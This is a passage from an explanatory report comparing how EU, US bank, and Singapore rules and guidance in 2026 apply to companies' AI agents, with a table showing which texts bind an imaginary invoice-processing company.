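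The delay covers only part of the Act. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to treat it as a broad pause, and European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, confirms that the Act already applies in part. Mills lists Article 50's transparency rules among those that kept their date of 2 August 2026. Under these rules, if a system deals directly with people, its provider must design it so that they know it is AI, unless this is obvious. If the company built its supplier-enquiry agent itself, this duty now applies to the agent's replies to suppliers in Germany, even though the agent isn't high-risk.

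### What US bank regulators expect

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from decisions based on models. The new guidance, SR 26-2, covers statistical models and conventional machine learning but excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

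The new guidance is also less specific than the old. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's comparison, *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), notes that the 2011 text called for banks to review each model at least once a year and to plan for the failure of a vendor's service. SR 26-2 sets no review interval and doesn't explicitly call for such plans. It also states that banks will not face supervisory criticism simply for departing from it.

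The exclusion can mean that the guidance covers only part of a process. For example, a bank's agent might collect an applicant's data, send it to a conventional credit-scoring model and act on the score. The guidance covers the scoring model but not the agent. If the agent records a debt as income, that mistake occurs outside the guidance's scope.

Banks' agents are still subject to other rules. SR 26-2 says that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for tools outside its scope, and a footnote adds that regulators may act against violations of law and unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor model risk management. Quartz (2026) reported in June that examiners were assessing AI with their existing tools for model risk, outside vendors and consumer protection. Banks also had to show how they would disentangle themselves from a vendor whose system was compromised,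 even though the guidance had dropped vendor plans. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that US regulators were asking banks whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems.

An opinion article in American Banker agreed that the 2011 framework didn't fit large language models, but argued that regulators had removed it without replacing it. It said examiners would still ask how a bank tests and monitors its agents, and the bank would have to guess what answer was good enough. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, said the agencies planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". No request had appeared by early December, more than seven months later.

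The OCC has since filled part of the gap by itself with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework issued on 4 November for the examiners who assess national banks. The title refers to ordinary AI as well as more advanced systems because the OCC took the term from a recent executive order. The framework's 16 components include permitted use, human control, vendor risk, monitoring and internal audit.

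The OCC (2026) suggests that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, regardless of how advanced the technology is. In its example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. By this standard, a bank would need to control an invoice agent more closely than a writing assistant that uses a much better model.

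Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises further points that match the oversight cycle. A bank may document what an agent is allowed to do, name an owner, and reassess each use before launch and after a material change. The framework creates no enforceable requirements, but it indicates what an examiner might ask, and a bank without an answer could have trouble showing that it manages its risks.

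The OCC supervises only some banks. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and that their umbrella group published its own questions, document lists and risk tiers in September. Banks with similar agents may therefore face different questions depending on who supervises them.

### How Singapore's guidance differs

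Singapore has chosen voluntary guidance for agents in all industries. The IMDA framework applies equally to companies that build agents and those that buy them. It recommends that they limit risks before launch, make people meaningfully accountable, add technical controls throughout an agent's life and inform its users. MDDI calls it a living document, and IMDA had already revised it by May. Ignoring the framework is not itself illegal, but Singapore's ordinary laws, such as those on personal data, still apply to a company's agents.

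The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which regulates banks and insurers, can apply more pressure. In November 2025 it proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions, covering agents as well as older kinds of AI. The proposal called for board oversight, an inventory of AI uses, a rating of how much each use matters, and controls throughout the AI's life cycle. A final version may differ, so institutions will need MAS's latest text.

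MAS guidelines are not law either, and failing to follow them is not an offence. But MAS can consider an institution's compliance when it assesses how risky that institution is. That makes the guidelines more like American supervisory guidance than like IMDA's framework, which no examiner checks companies against. Unlike SR 26-2, the MAS proposal covers agents.

### What is binding, and what no rule settles

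| Text | Status in December 2026 | Effect on the imaginary company |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Would cover a recruitment agent, but probably not the invoice agent |
| EU AI Act, transparency | Binding | Applies to the supplier-enquiry agent in Germany |
| SR 26-2 | Guidance for banks that excludes agents | None, since the company isn't a bank |
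| OCC framework | Guide for examiners | None, but a useful list of questions |
| IMDA framework | Voluntary | Useful advice |
| MAS guidelines | Supervisory guidance, proposed in 2025 | None |
| Contract with the vendor | Binding on both parties | Sets the notice, logs and reports the company can demand |

Voluntary standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 can also become binding if a customer writes them into a contract. Otherwise, the company's strictest duties for the invoice agent probably come from laws that don't mention agents, such as those on accounting, tax and personal data.

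None of these texts says how often a company must re-test an agent. The EU AI Act requires monitoring but sets no fixed interval, and SR 26-2 dropped the yearly minimum even for the models it covers. The invoice company therefore has to justify its own schedule of testing weekly and after known changes. It should record the costs and failure rates behind that choice so that an auditor can dispute them.

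The texts also don't include an acceptable error rate for an agent like this one, or a limit on how many payments a clerk can properly review in a day. The head of finance has to set both, based on the company's own losses and how many planted errors clerks catch.

Responsibility is also unclear when agents from different companies deal with each other. In the lift contract, for example, both companies had a chance to notice the wrong price. Who bears the loss may depend on general contract law and could differ between countries. The two companies can avoid much of the dispute by agreeing in advance that the signed quote overrides any order or invoice that an agent produces.
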